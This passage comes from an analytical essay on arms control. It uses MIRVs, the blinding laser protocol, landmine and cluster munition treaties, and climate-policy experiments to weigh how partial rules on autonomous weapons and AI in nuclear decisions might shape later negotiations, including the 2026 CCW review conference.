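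By then engineers could put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. These multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, let a state add warheads without building another silo. In 1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, warned that if negotiators left some weapons out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) uses American records to show why the White House left MIRVs out anyway.

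President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger believed the United States was ahead in MIRVs and would stay ahead. In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban, but Kieninger writes that Kissinger chose terms the Soviet Union would refuse. The proposal prohibited testing and deployment but not production, and required on-site inspections. Moscow responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and required no inspections. The Americans had almost completed their tests, while the Soviet Union still needed to carry out its own.

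Kissinger's scientific advisers and an official committee under John McCloy thought that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors, so verification was not the real obstacle. McCloy also doubted that the two sides could negotiate a ban later if they dropped it from the package. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where he saw a significant American advantage. This shift was deliberate, and it fits Krishna's finding that the partial trade deals with the most political support can be the ones that protect an existing advantage.

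The American lead did not last, because the Soviet Union began to deploy MIRVs in 1974. The missile counts in the table come from Podvig (2008), *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, and leave out some older types. The warhead totals are estimates from Norris and Cochran (1997), *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, and cover all Soviet strategic warheads, including those on submarines and bombers.

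| Year | Soviet land-based intercontinental missiles | Soviet strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 1,293 | 2,550 |
| 1976 | 1,416 | 4,005 |
| 1979 | 1,416 | 6,700 |
| 1989 | 1,398 | 11,540 |

This race began before SALT I. The United States started testing MIRVs in 1968, and its first MIRV-capable missiles were on alert in August 1970. In 1969 and 1970, the Soviet Union began developing the three missiles that would carry its MIRVs. But SALT I froze launchers, which left adding warheads as one of the main ways to expand. Kieninger concludes that the agreement spurred the arms race.

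The growth in warheads also damaged the relations that the next treaty depended on. Many Americans came to fear that Soviet missiles could destroy nearly all American missiles in a surprise attack, and opponents of the SALT II treaty used that fear against it. Podvig shows from Soviet documents that the Soviet missiles were much less accurate than American intelligence believed. They barely reached the estimated capability in 1991, a decade later than predicted.

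Yet the gap also became a subject of later talks. In 1974 the two sides agreed on a framework that allowed each 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could have multiple warheads, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. The 1991 START treaty then limited each side to 6,000 warheads, according to StrategyPage's *Strategic Weapons* (2011). New START, its 2010 successor, also counted deployed warheads, and U.S. government figures for March 2019 show 1,365 American and 1,461 Russian ones.

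McCloy was therefore slightly too pessimistic about later limits. It took 19 years to get a ceiling on warheads, and that ceiling was more than twice the Soviet total in 1972. A ban on MIRVs would have been easier to accept before either side had built its forces around them.

### What the blinding laser ban left legal

Armies use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, but a strong enough beam can destroy a person's sight. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" that could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device for jamming enemy optics that could also permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. States banned blinding laser weapons that October, before any army had used them in battle, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, an account by an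 ICRC lawyer (Doswald-Beck, 1996).

The ban covers the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It leaves out several things that many delegates wanted. The ICRC had proposed to ban blinding as a method of warfare, but the United States considered that phrase too ambiguous. Britain and the United States also feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident with a range-finder could face war crimes charges. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The conference was mainly about landmines, and its chairman had set aside four half-day sessions for lasers.

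The protocol also permits "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily. CNAS thinks this is partly why the protocol has succeeded, since armies can disable an enemy for a while without lasting harm.

The protocol on blinding laser weapons states part of what it still allows. Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of the "legitimate" military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. A government can therefore cite the treaty to defend such lasers. Human Rights Watch had warned that the American policy behind much of the wording seemed designed to let every existing US laser programme continue. It pointed out that a laser aimed at someone using binoculars would blind the person and leave the binoculars intact.

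The fate of the LCMS suggests that the warning was too gloomy. The US Army was ordered to end the programme on 5 October, a week before the conference adopted the protocol, even though it could have argued that the device was meant for optics and so was still legal. The stigma of blinding thus seems to have affected at least one weapon that the protocol arguably allowed.

States have not extended the protocol, although the conference's final declaration of May 1996 recognised the need for a "total prohibition" of blinding lasers. They have had little reason to, because armies value the lasers that remain legal and the ban has held, so there is no large group of blinded veterans to demand a stricter one.

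### Anti-vehicle mines

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty covers mines that a person sets off and excludes those designed for vehicles. Anti-vehicle mines can still kill civilians in buses and keep aid convoys off the roads. In 2001 the United States, which had not joined the 1997 treaty, and Denmark began seeking a new CCW protocol to restrict them.

More than 40 countries came to support the proposals, according to Reaching Critical Will. The proposals would have required every anti-vehicle mine to contain at least as much metal as eight grammes of iron, so that a detector could find it. Outside marked and recorded areas, armies could have used only mines that destroy themselves after a time. States could not agree on these points or on how to record and clear minefields. They also disagreed about fuses, because a person can set off a mine meant for a truck if its fuse is sensitive enough.

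Arms Control Today's *Anti-Vehicle Mines Proposal Falters* reports that by 2005 American officials were losing patience with what one called "perpetual negotiations". The talks on anti-vehicle mines collapsed at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2006. According to the United Nations record, South Korea's delegate regretted that states "were not really even willing to negotiate an agreement". The conference set aside up to two days for further discussion in 2007. The Arms Control Association's *Cluster Munition, Anti-Vehicle Mine Limits Sought* describes how, with no agreement, the United States, Australia, Denmark and others issued a voluntary declaration. Ten years later, a report by GICHD (2016), a demining centre in Geneva, found that no specific international action had followed.

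The disputes in the CCW suggest that military usefulness and the consensus rule explain the failure to agree on new rules for anti-vehicle mines better than any permission implied by the 1997 treaty, which had just banned other mines. Armies use anti-vehicle mines to stop tanks or steer them into the open, and a mine that is easy for deminers to find is also easy for the enemy to find. Under the consensus rule, a few states that cared about this were enough to block the others. The 1997 treaty may have contributed by taking the mines that drew the most public attention out of the discussion, but the United States still pressed for new rules.

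The cases differ in who suffered from the gap. Cruisers and warheads became expensive and dangerous for the same governments that had left them unlimited, and those governments resumed negotiations. Anti-vehicle mines mostly hurt drivers, passengers and people waiting for aid, who have no say in the CCW. Displacement may therefore do less lasting harm to a broader rule than acceptance does, though four cases are too few to be confident.

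### AI around the launch decision

The nuclear pledges cover the decision to launch and, in some versions, critical steps before and after it. They leave governments free to use AI in early warning and decision support, and to use AI-guided conventional weapons against an enemy's nuclear forces. States are interested in all of these uses. In October 2025, Su and colleagues wrote that states are motivated to put AI into nuclear systems by the hope of a strategic advantage and the fear of falling behind. They also reported that nuclear-armed states had begun to account for advanced conventional weapons in their nuclear doctrines.

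The pledges did not displace competition into any of this. The 1922 treaty freed shipyards and money that had been going into battleships. A promise not to let a machine launch nuclear weapons frees almost nothing, because no government was spending much on automating the launch decision. Automated early warning is also far older than the pledges. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system falsely reported an American missile attack. Governments want AI for this work because sensors produce more data than people can sift, and because faster analysis might give a leader more time.

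Conventional strikes on nuclear forces also have other causes. Ukrainian drones have hit Russian bombers and early-warning radars, but Ukraine has made no nuclear pledge and was fighting off an invasion when it launched them.

Competition outside the pledges could still weaken the human control they protect. A state that fears losing its missiles to a sudden conventional strike may decide to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, a posture that Su and colleagues consider destabilising. The leader would still make the decision, as every pledge requires, but within a few minutes and based on a software warning. SALT I had a similar weakness, since its limits on launchers gave less reassurance as each launcher came to carry more warheads.

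The pledges themselves are more likely to imply permission for other uses of AI than to shift competition towards them. They separate the decision to use nuclear weapons from the "support" for it, and "support" sounds as harmless as "conventional" did in 1991. The three Western nuclear powers repeated their pledge when they rejected the General Assembly's resolution on nuclear command, but they would very likely have rejected it anyway, so this shows only that they can use the pledge as a defence. The evidence would be stronger if a government that used to worry about AI in early warning now said that the pledge had dealt with the problem.

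### Vehicles and buildings after a ban on targeting people

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would leave autonomous attacks on vehicles and buildings to the existing law of war. No such ban exists, so it cannot have pushed anyone towards those targets, and the first autonomous weapons already targeted objects. The Phalanx shoots at missiles and the Harpy at radars, partly because missiles and radars give off signals that a machine can recognise more easily than it can recognise a soldier.

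Some governments evidently want to keep a wide choice of targets, since the limit to military objects disappeared from the GGE's draft before the final session in September 2026. Ukraine's drone strikes on parked bombers show the military demand. But Ukraine made those strikes because it was at war, and the limit was deleted because governments were reluctant to accept new restrictions. Neither the strikes nor the deletion shows how much money armies are moving into autonomous attacks on vehicles and buildings, and budgets seldom separate drones by the targets their software can select.

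If states adopted the ban, competition could shift to other weapons much faster than it did at sea. A navy needed years to design and build a cruiser. A manufacturer with a drone that recognises infantry could retrain the same software on trucks, keep the airframe and production line, and sell the drone as a legal weapon. Unlike the nuclear pledge, the ban would also take away something armies want, so there would be development work to redirect to other weapons.

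The disputes over destroyers and mine fuses suggest that manufacturers would first look for targets that count as objects but reliably have people with them, such as motorcycles, tents or small boats. The ICRC's proposed wording on target profiles that represent people is meant to prevent this, much as the 1930 negotiators limited what could count as a destroyer. Motorcycles would still be hard to classify, because a motorcycle is a vehicle but its rider is nearly always on it and fully exposed.

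The ban could also make attacks on vehicles more acceptable. After its supporters had spent years explaining that machines must not select people, a defence ministry could reply that its drones select only trucks. Passengers' deaths would then look like ordinary collateral damage, even though no human had chosen that truck. The end of the LCMS suggests that the opposite could happen. If the public came to believe that governments had condemned any autonomous attack with people nearby, armies might drop some weapons that the ban allowed.

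Drafters can influence which of these happens. They could avoid anything like Article 3 of the laser protocol, which calls some uses of the remaining weapons legitimate. A temporary limit on the remaining weapons would probably do more than a sentence about the need for a wider ban, since a similar sentence about lasers has led to nothing in 30 years. For instance, states could adopt the ICRC's limit to targets such as tanks and warships until they agree on a general rule, so that armies would not build up large stocks of drones for attacking ordinary vehicles.

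## When a weak result moves states to another forum

In May 1996 the CCW's parties adopted new rules on landmines that many of them thought far too weak. Nineteen months later, 122 states signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which they had negotiated outside the CCW and without its consensus rule. When a narrow result is poor enough, other governments may stop waiting for the pivotal state and write a stronger treaty themselves. The bargaining model can't easily account for this, because in it a general rule is worthless without that state.

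### From the mines protocol to the Ottawa treaty

The CCW had restricted mines since 1980, but its original protocol did not apply to civil wars, where armies and rebels laid many of them. Six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and France asked for a conference to strengthen the protocol. Delegates met in Vienna in autumn 1995 and agreed on the blinding laser ban, but could not agree on mines. They adopted an amended protocol on 3 May 1996, after two more sessions in Geneva.

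The new text covered civil wars and required anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find. At least nine in ten mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves within 30 days. But soldiers could still lay ordinary long-lived mines by hand inside fenced and guarded areas, and states could put off the main technical rules for nine years.

By then about 40 governments wanted a full ban. Their diplomats had begun meeting campaigners alongside the Geneva sessions, and as the conference closed, Canada invited them to Ottawa to plan next steps. Fifty states participated fully in the Ottawa meeting that October. On the last day, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised even close allies by inviting everyone back to sign a treaty by the end of 1997.

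Austria supplied a draft, which governments discussed in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels over the following months. The United States preferred to take the subject to the Conference on Disarmament, which also decides by consensus and never began negotiations on it. The organisers of the final talks, held in Oslo in September 1997, admitted as full participants only governments that had endorsed a declaration in favour of a complete ban, which kept out most of the states that would have used a veto. They also allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, so no single participant could block the treaty.

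The United States joined the negotiations late and asked for exceptions, including for mines in Korea and mines packed with anti-tank mines. In the CCW, any of these demands could have held up the text. In Oslo, the other governments refused them, and the United States withdrew a day before the rest adopted the treaty.

The Oslo negotiators still made some use of the amended protocol. It defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, and campaigners feared that states would claim some other primary purpose for mines they wanted to keep. The negotiators kept most of the definition but removed "primarily".

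Support for a ban predated the weak protocol. Campaigners had won over 40 governments, and Belgium had banned the mines at home in 1995. The protocol mainly removed the reason to wait, because the CCW had finished its work on mines and did not plan another review conference until 2001. A somewhat better text, such as one banning every mine without a self-destruct mechanism, might have kept more of those governments in the CCW.

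### Cluster munitions and the protocol that 50 states refused

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground like landmines. Israel fired huge numbers of these munitions into southern Lebanon in the last days of its 2006 war with Hezbollah. At the CCW's Review Conference that November, which also gave up on anti-vehicle mines, some 25 states asked for a treaty on cluster munitions and got only a promise of further discussion. Norway responded by announcing talks of its own.

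In Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments committed to concluding a treaty on cluster munitions by the end of 2008. Negotiators from 107 states adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 states signed it that December. As with the mine ban, most of the treaty's support comes from countries that were willing to accept a prohibition from the start.

The talks outside the CCW also had an effect inside it. The United States had opposed negotiating on cluster munitions in 2006. In June 2007, four months after the Oslo meeting, it supported negotiating on them in the CCW, and by November the CCW's experts had a mandate to do so. Nothing else seems likely to have changed American policy so quickly. A government that prefers a consensus forum has a reason to support negotiations there once other states have started them elsewhere.

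Four years later, the CCW had a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones that met a reliability standard or had a safeguard such as a self-destruct fuse. States could have kept using some of the banned munitions for up to twelve years. There was a reasonable case for accepting the draft, because the United States, Russia and China had stayed out of the 2008 convention, and Washington said the protocol would oblige it to destroy more than two million munitions.

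About 50 states rejected the draft CCW protocol on cluster munitions in November 2011. They objected that it would authorise weapons that most of them had just agreed to ban, so an army could go on using those weapons and cite international law in its defence. The ICRC raised similar objections. The draft failed, and the CCW did not produce another.

It is hard to tell whether the 50 states were right to refuse the protocol. The Pentagon had its own plan to stop using unreliable cluster munitions after 2018, but it dropped that plan in 2017, and in 2023 the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine. A binding protocol would have been harder to drop, but this one would have left most cluster munitions made after 1980 legal, provided they had a safeguard. The 50 states at least lost little by refusing, since many of them already had the treaty they wanted.

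### How the absent powers behaved

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither treaty. Some have partly followed the treaties' rules anyway. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War and stopped producing them in 1997. Some of its allies that had joined the ban, including Norway, had the United States remove mines stored on their territory. International trade in the mines almost disappeared. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them.

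The treaties are only part of the reason for American restraint. Congress halted American mine exports in 1992, under pressure from the campaign that later won the ban. The restraint has also depended on who was president. Barack Obama limited American mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. Biden then approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine in November 2024.

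Russia has shown much less restraint. Its forces have laid mines across Ukraine on an enormous scale since 2022 and have fired cluster munitions since the first days of the invasion. The victims included people in Ukraine, which had itself given up anti-personnel mines.

Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first state to do so. Five of Russia's neighbours (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) then gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban treaty, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026. Their governments argued that they could not deny themselves a weapon that Russia would use against them. Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty binds a state at war until the war ends. It announced instead that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

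Despite these withdrawals, about 160 states remain in the mine ban, including Norway, which also borders Russia. As for the cluster munitions convention, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) reports that states met in Laos this autumn to discuss those weapons. The five states that withdrew had each kept their promise for more than a decade, but they left when an attack by a state outside the treaty looked possible, which is when the promise would have mattered most.

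### Five days and a night in Geneva

Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons was growing before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, more than 40 states were ready to negotiate on the GGE's draft at the start of the group's March session and more than 70 by the end. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that Jurist describes as "supporting or open to" a binding text, though a state can fit that description without being ready to leave the CCW for one.

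Governments brought three main ideas about what the GGE should do next, and the table compares them with the result. The table draws on the most detailed account of the final document, Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
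| Peruvian committee chair | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | Instrument, legal form undecided | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

The American paper, dated 4 November, argued that governments could update a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians. The seven states replied in their own paper that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements while drafting a protocol, rather than repeat the same discussion.

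Russia's first objections were about who could speak at the conference, not about weapons. The day before it opened, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Moscow to challenge the custom of letting observers such as the European Union speak. Moscow did, and the dispute disrupted the first day, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026). The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. It also failed to agree on the introductory part of its final declaration or to carry out the formal review of the convention for which it was held.

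Talks on the mandate continued behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the tone is partisan, but the sequence is specific:

- Earlier in the week, a clear majority backed the Peruvian text, under which states would negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
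- By Thursday evening, brackets surrounded all its main parts, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room could explain.
- During the night this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption.
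- At about 2 a.m. the text still said "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 both were gone, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

The conference ended just before five on Saturday morning, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly told colleagues that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. That may have been true, or it may have been a way to avoid arguing about the substance.

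How much the United States contributed to the result is less certain. The Reuters report *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, but describes Russia as the one repeatedly taking the floor with objections and small amendments. By 2 a.m. the majority had already met the main American demand by dropping the requirement that the text be binding. The last concessions seem to have been for Russia. If Russia had given way earlier, the United States might have had to object more openly.

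### What the parties agreed

Under its mandate, the GGE must draft, by consensus, an instrument that specifies how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how to put that law into practice. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. It meets from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and the parties hold their annual meeting that November.

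This is progress of a sort. In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and in 2023 they told it to formulate elements of an instrument. Now they have asked for the instrument itself. Russia's insistence on "elaborate" returned the treaty's supporters to the verb used in 2021, but they gained something in what the group is asked to produce.

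The group has twenty days to do this, fewer than any of the three proposals would have given it. It spent thirty days on the elements alone. A single government can also block a binding protocol, either when the group writes its recommendation or when the parties consider it.

A CCW protocol binds only the states that ratify it. In May 2026, the blinding laser protocol had 111 parties, against 128 for the convention. Russia could have let the others negotiate a protocol and then declined to join. But it spent a night preventing those negotiations, which suggests that it expects some harm from a treaty it would never sign. Perhaps it worries about the stigma of a text that defines which weapons are unacceptable and carries the authority of a forum it belongs to. It may instead have feared a precedent or had no instructions. If it does worry about stigma, supporters of a treaty have more influence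 over Russia than its conduct in Ukraine suggests.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, called the mandate a "significant step forward" in a release that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but it took the large majority in favour of one as a strong signal and repeated its call for a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Associated Press quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complaining that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

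The Swiss assessment is easier to defend if the alternative was no mandate at all. On the last day, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, warned that states could not leave "with empty hands", although Brazil was one of the seven states that had asked for a protocol within a year. Unlike the 50 states that refused the cluster munitions draft in 2011, Brazil and its allies had no treaty to fall back on, and they accepted a much weaker text than they had wanted.

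### Wait until 2028 or leave

Some campaigners were already calling for a process outside the CCW as the night session began, and Løvold concluded the next morning that states serious about protections against AI weapons "will now have to pursue them elsewhere". In both earlier cases, though, a foreign ministry offered its capital as the venue, Canada's as the mines conference closed and Norway's as the 2006 conference closed.

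Many of the likely organisers have experience of moving talks to another forum. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, four of the seven states behind the one-year proposal, led the Oslo talks on cluster munitions, as did Peru. Belgium hosted the 1997 meeting where governments endorsed the aim of a mine ban.

The November mandate gives them a reason to delay leaving that Canada and Norway did not have. In 1996 the CCW had finished its work on mines, and in 2006 it offered only more discussion of cluster munitions. This time it has promised a text and a recommendation in two years. A government that leaves now will be accused of abandoning the talks just as drafting begins. The UN and the ICRC would also find it awkward to support an early departure, since in August they said that the conference "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules, as PBS reports in *UN and Red Cross step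 up call for international rules*. The modest improvement in the mandate therefore makes a departure before 2028 less likely than a complete failure would have.

The earlier treaties help estimate how long waiting would delay a new one. The mine ban took 14 months from Axworthy's invitation to signature, and the cluster munitions convention took 22 months from the first Oslo meeting. At the same pace, a process that started in early 2027 would produce a treaty during 2028, while one that started after a failed CCW meeting in late 2028 would produce it during 2030. Armies are buying autonomous drones quickly enough for those two years to matter, especially if each year of purchases makes the rule harder to accept.

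States need not choose between the two. The cluster munitions talks ran alongside the CCW's from 2007, and the competition seems to have made Washington more willing to negotiate in the CCW. A group of governments could use 2027 to agree on a declaration of aims and a draft while taking full part in the GGE. If the CCW then produced a binding protocol with real limits, they could drop the draft. I think this is their best option, and a credible threat to leave is probably also the best way to get more from the CCW. The risk is that the large powers would respond as they did on cluster munitions, with a protocol that legalises what the other text would ban.

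My guess is that most governments will stay until the 2028 meeting. The deadline also makes it harder to keep them afterwards, because a third mandate would look like a repeat of the earlier ones. I would change that guess if, before then, Russia contested the agenda again at a March session and the group drafted nothing, or if a government offered to host talks.

### What the General Assembly or a separate treaty would need

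The General Assembly can convene a negotiating conference by majority vote. It did so for the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, which 122 states adopted within seven months of the resolution that set up the talks. The Assembly can also adopt a text that a few states have blocked elsewhere, as it did with the comprehensive test ban. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020.

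An Assembly process would include more than 60 UN members that don't belong to the CCW. It could also cover police use, which the CCW does not. Human Rights Watch notes in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) that in September the GGE narrowed its final report from all international law to the law of war and deleted references to ethics and weapon design. A conference with majority voting could restore the broader scope and the deleted references.

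But the Assembly has not been moving in this direction. It did not require more talks after those in New York in 2025 because, according to Stop Killer Robots, the sponsors of that year's resolution wanted to support the GGE's work. This October's resolution also asked the CCW to negotiate. Some of the 163 governments that voted for it did so because the CCW includes the military powers, and they may vote differently on a conference those powers would boycott. Supporters of a new forum would need a resolution that names a conference, sets its dates and lets it decide by vote. Their next regular opportunity is the First Committee's session in autumn 2027.

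To start, a separate treaty process on the Ottawa model would need only a host, a few organising governments and a statement of aims that participants accept before they join. Money should not be a serious obstacle, since ten days of GGE meetings cost about $350,000.

The statement of aims would be the hard part. The Ottawa and Oslo treaties each banned a single kind of weapon. A general rule of human control would not be limited to one kind, and the 98 states have not said what they would count as control. A ban on autonomous anti-personnel weapons would fit the earlier pattern much better. Both treaties tightened the rules only for the weapon that the CCW had failed to deal with, so anti-vehicle mines are still largely unregulated. Leaving the CCW has so far produced stronger agreements but not broader ones, and states that left to write a general rule would be trying something new.

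### A general rule without the United States, Russia and China

Japan's position illustrates the argument against moving to another forum. In 2024 it told the UN that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and that every state with the technology should take part. Nihon Jiji Shimbun supports this position, arguing that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unrestricted.

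The withdrawals from the mine ban give this argument much more force than it had in 1997. Finland and the Baltic states gave up mines when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely. They would have to decide whether to give up autonomous drones after seeing the war in Ukraine. If a treaty simply banned such drones, the states nearest to Russia would probably refuse to join, and the rest of NATO would be reluctant to widen the difference between their own treaty obligations and those of these allies.

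A rule of human control would restrict states such as Estonia and Poland less than the mine ban did. They could keep air defences and perhaps most of their drones, as long as commanders set limits or an operator chose the targets. How much the rule would weaken them in a war depends on how often jamming cuts the operator off, and on whether a drone may finish an attack that a human has already approved. Drafters who want these states as members would have to get those details right. They would have a stronger reason to try than the drafters of the mine ban, who worked when few Europeans expected to need mines.

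A treaty would probably affect the absent powers less than the mine ban did. The United States seldom needed anti-personnel mines, and a public that had seen photographs of amputees cared whether it used them, but it expects to need autonomous weapons against China. The trade in autonomous weapons is also harder to stop, since a drone that hunts people can use the same camera and chip as one that inspects crops. Pressure from allies might have more effect. If Germany or South Korea accepted a rule on human control, American forces that planned to fight beside them would have to consider which systems their partners could lawfully use or host. This pressure would be weaker if negotiators copied the clause in the cluster munitions convention that allows members to fight alongside states that use the weapon.

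China is the least predictable of the three. It abstained in October while the United States and Russia voted against, and it eventually joined the Arms Trade Treaty. But it has never joined the mine ban treaty or the cluster munitions convention. A draft that left China some freedom to interpret human control might attract it, and would give other members the same freedom.

States may well end up with two sets of rules, as they did for mines. The amended protocol of 1996 binds the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, none of which has joined the mine ban. For autonomous weapons, the major powers might accept a modest CCW text in 2028 while a smaller group adopts stricter rules. The mine ban was possible because the weak protocol did not legalise mines for the states that wanted to ban them or prevent those states from going further. Supporters of a general rule could ask for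 the CCW text to state that it does not prejudice stricter agreements, though Russia might oppose this.

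## Whether partial success uses up pressure and diplomatic effort

If the CCW adopted a modest text, a group of states that wanted stricter rules would need ministers, diplomats and voters who still cared about the subject. Critics of small steps expect that interest to fade. People who hear that leaders have promised to keep humans in control may think the problem is solved, delegations may move on, and governments may cite the first agreement when they refuse a second. Researchers have found some evidence of weaker public support and crowded agendas, mostly on other subjects. There is much less evidence that governments use one agreement on military AI as a reason to refuse another.

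### Energy saving and support for a carbon tax

The best experiments come from climate policy. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan urged people to save electricity. Seth Werfel, then a political science graduate student at Stanford, surveyed about 12,000 people there on whether they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions. He also gave half of them a checklist to tick off the energy-saving actions they took. This group was about 13 per cent less likely to support the tax, whatever their politics, according to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017).

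Werfel thinks the checklist made people feel they had done enough. He later sent it to about 200 people who had not received one before, and those who ticked the most boxes turned most strongly against the tax. Further surveys brought the total to more than 14,000 people, according to Scientific American. In these, a checklist with a single very easy action had no effect, but people who ticked a box to say that recycling was important were 15 per cent less likely to support the tax. That result is harder to explain by a feeling of having done enough, because the box did not ask them to report doing anything.

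*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) tested whether offering a second policy reduces support for a carbon tax. When participants could only accept or reject the tax, 70 per cent favoured it. Other participants could also choose a "nudge" that would make green energy the default for households, and far fewer of them favoured the tax, either alone or together with the nudge. The researchers found this effect across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking. They suggest that the nudge gives people false hope of solving the problem without considerable cost.

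Carnegie Mellon University reports that the effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve, and also when they explained that the government could use the revenue from the tax to cut other taxes. Learning how little the nudge would achieve did not change participants' support for it.

Other experiments show the opposite effect. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) reviews this research and notes that the loss of support for larger policies is often small. People asked to do one thing for the environment become much more willing to do a second if the two are very similar, such as buying efficient light bulbs and efficient appliances. By contrast, encouraging students to recycle plastic reduced their support for a campus nature reserve. Appeals to protect the environment can raise support for environmental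 policy, while appeals to save money can lower it. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown, 2022), a later study of the agricultural sector, again found that small measures weakened support for national policy.

### How far this applies to weapons

A nuclear pledge, like the green energy nudge, requires little. A headline about two presidents agreeing on human control could suggest a much broader agreement than they made, and readers may not realise that the pledge leaves out drones. Hagmann and colleagues corrected a similar misunderstanding with a short explanation. The preamble of resolution 80/23, which few voters will read, offers a correction of this kind by stating that measures to reduce nuclear risk are no substitute for disarmament.

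An anti-personnel ban is closer to a general rule of human control in both subject and purpose. If people respond to treaties as they do to light bulbs and appliances, the ban might increase support for the rule. The effect would depend largely on how campaigners explained the ban. Presenting it as the end of "killer robots" would invite people to lose interest, while presenting it as part of a wider effort to keep humans in control would give them a reason to go on.

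The climate experiments probably exaggerate the risk among voters. A carbon tax would cost the participants money, which gave them a motive to prefer something cheaper. Most voters would not notice the burden of a rule on autonomous weapons, but armed forces would, so defence ministries are more likely to welcome a less demanding substitute. Their officials know what a pledge covers, though, so if they cited it as sufficient, they would more likely be using it as an excuse than misunderstanding it, and explaining its limits wouldn't change their minds.

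The surveys also recorded opinions shortly after people read about the alternative. Campaigns against weapons depend over several years on a much smaller group of committed people, who usually know when an agreement is only partial. Even so, the mass movement against nuclear weapons declined within a few years of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, partly because many people thought the danger had passed.

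Testing the effect on military AI directly would be inexpensive. Researchers could show one group a report of the Biden–Xi pledge, a second group the same report with a sentence explaining that the pledge does not cover conventional weapons, and a third group nothing. They would then ask everyone whether they support a treaty on autonomous weapons. If support fell only among those who read the report without the explanation, campaigners could welcome nuclear pledges as long as they kept explaining what the pledges do not cover.

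### Napalm and cluster munitions

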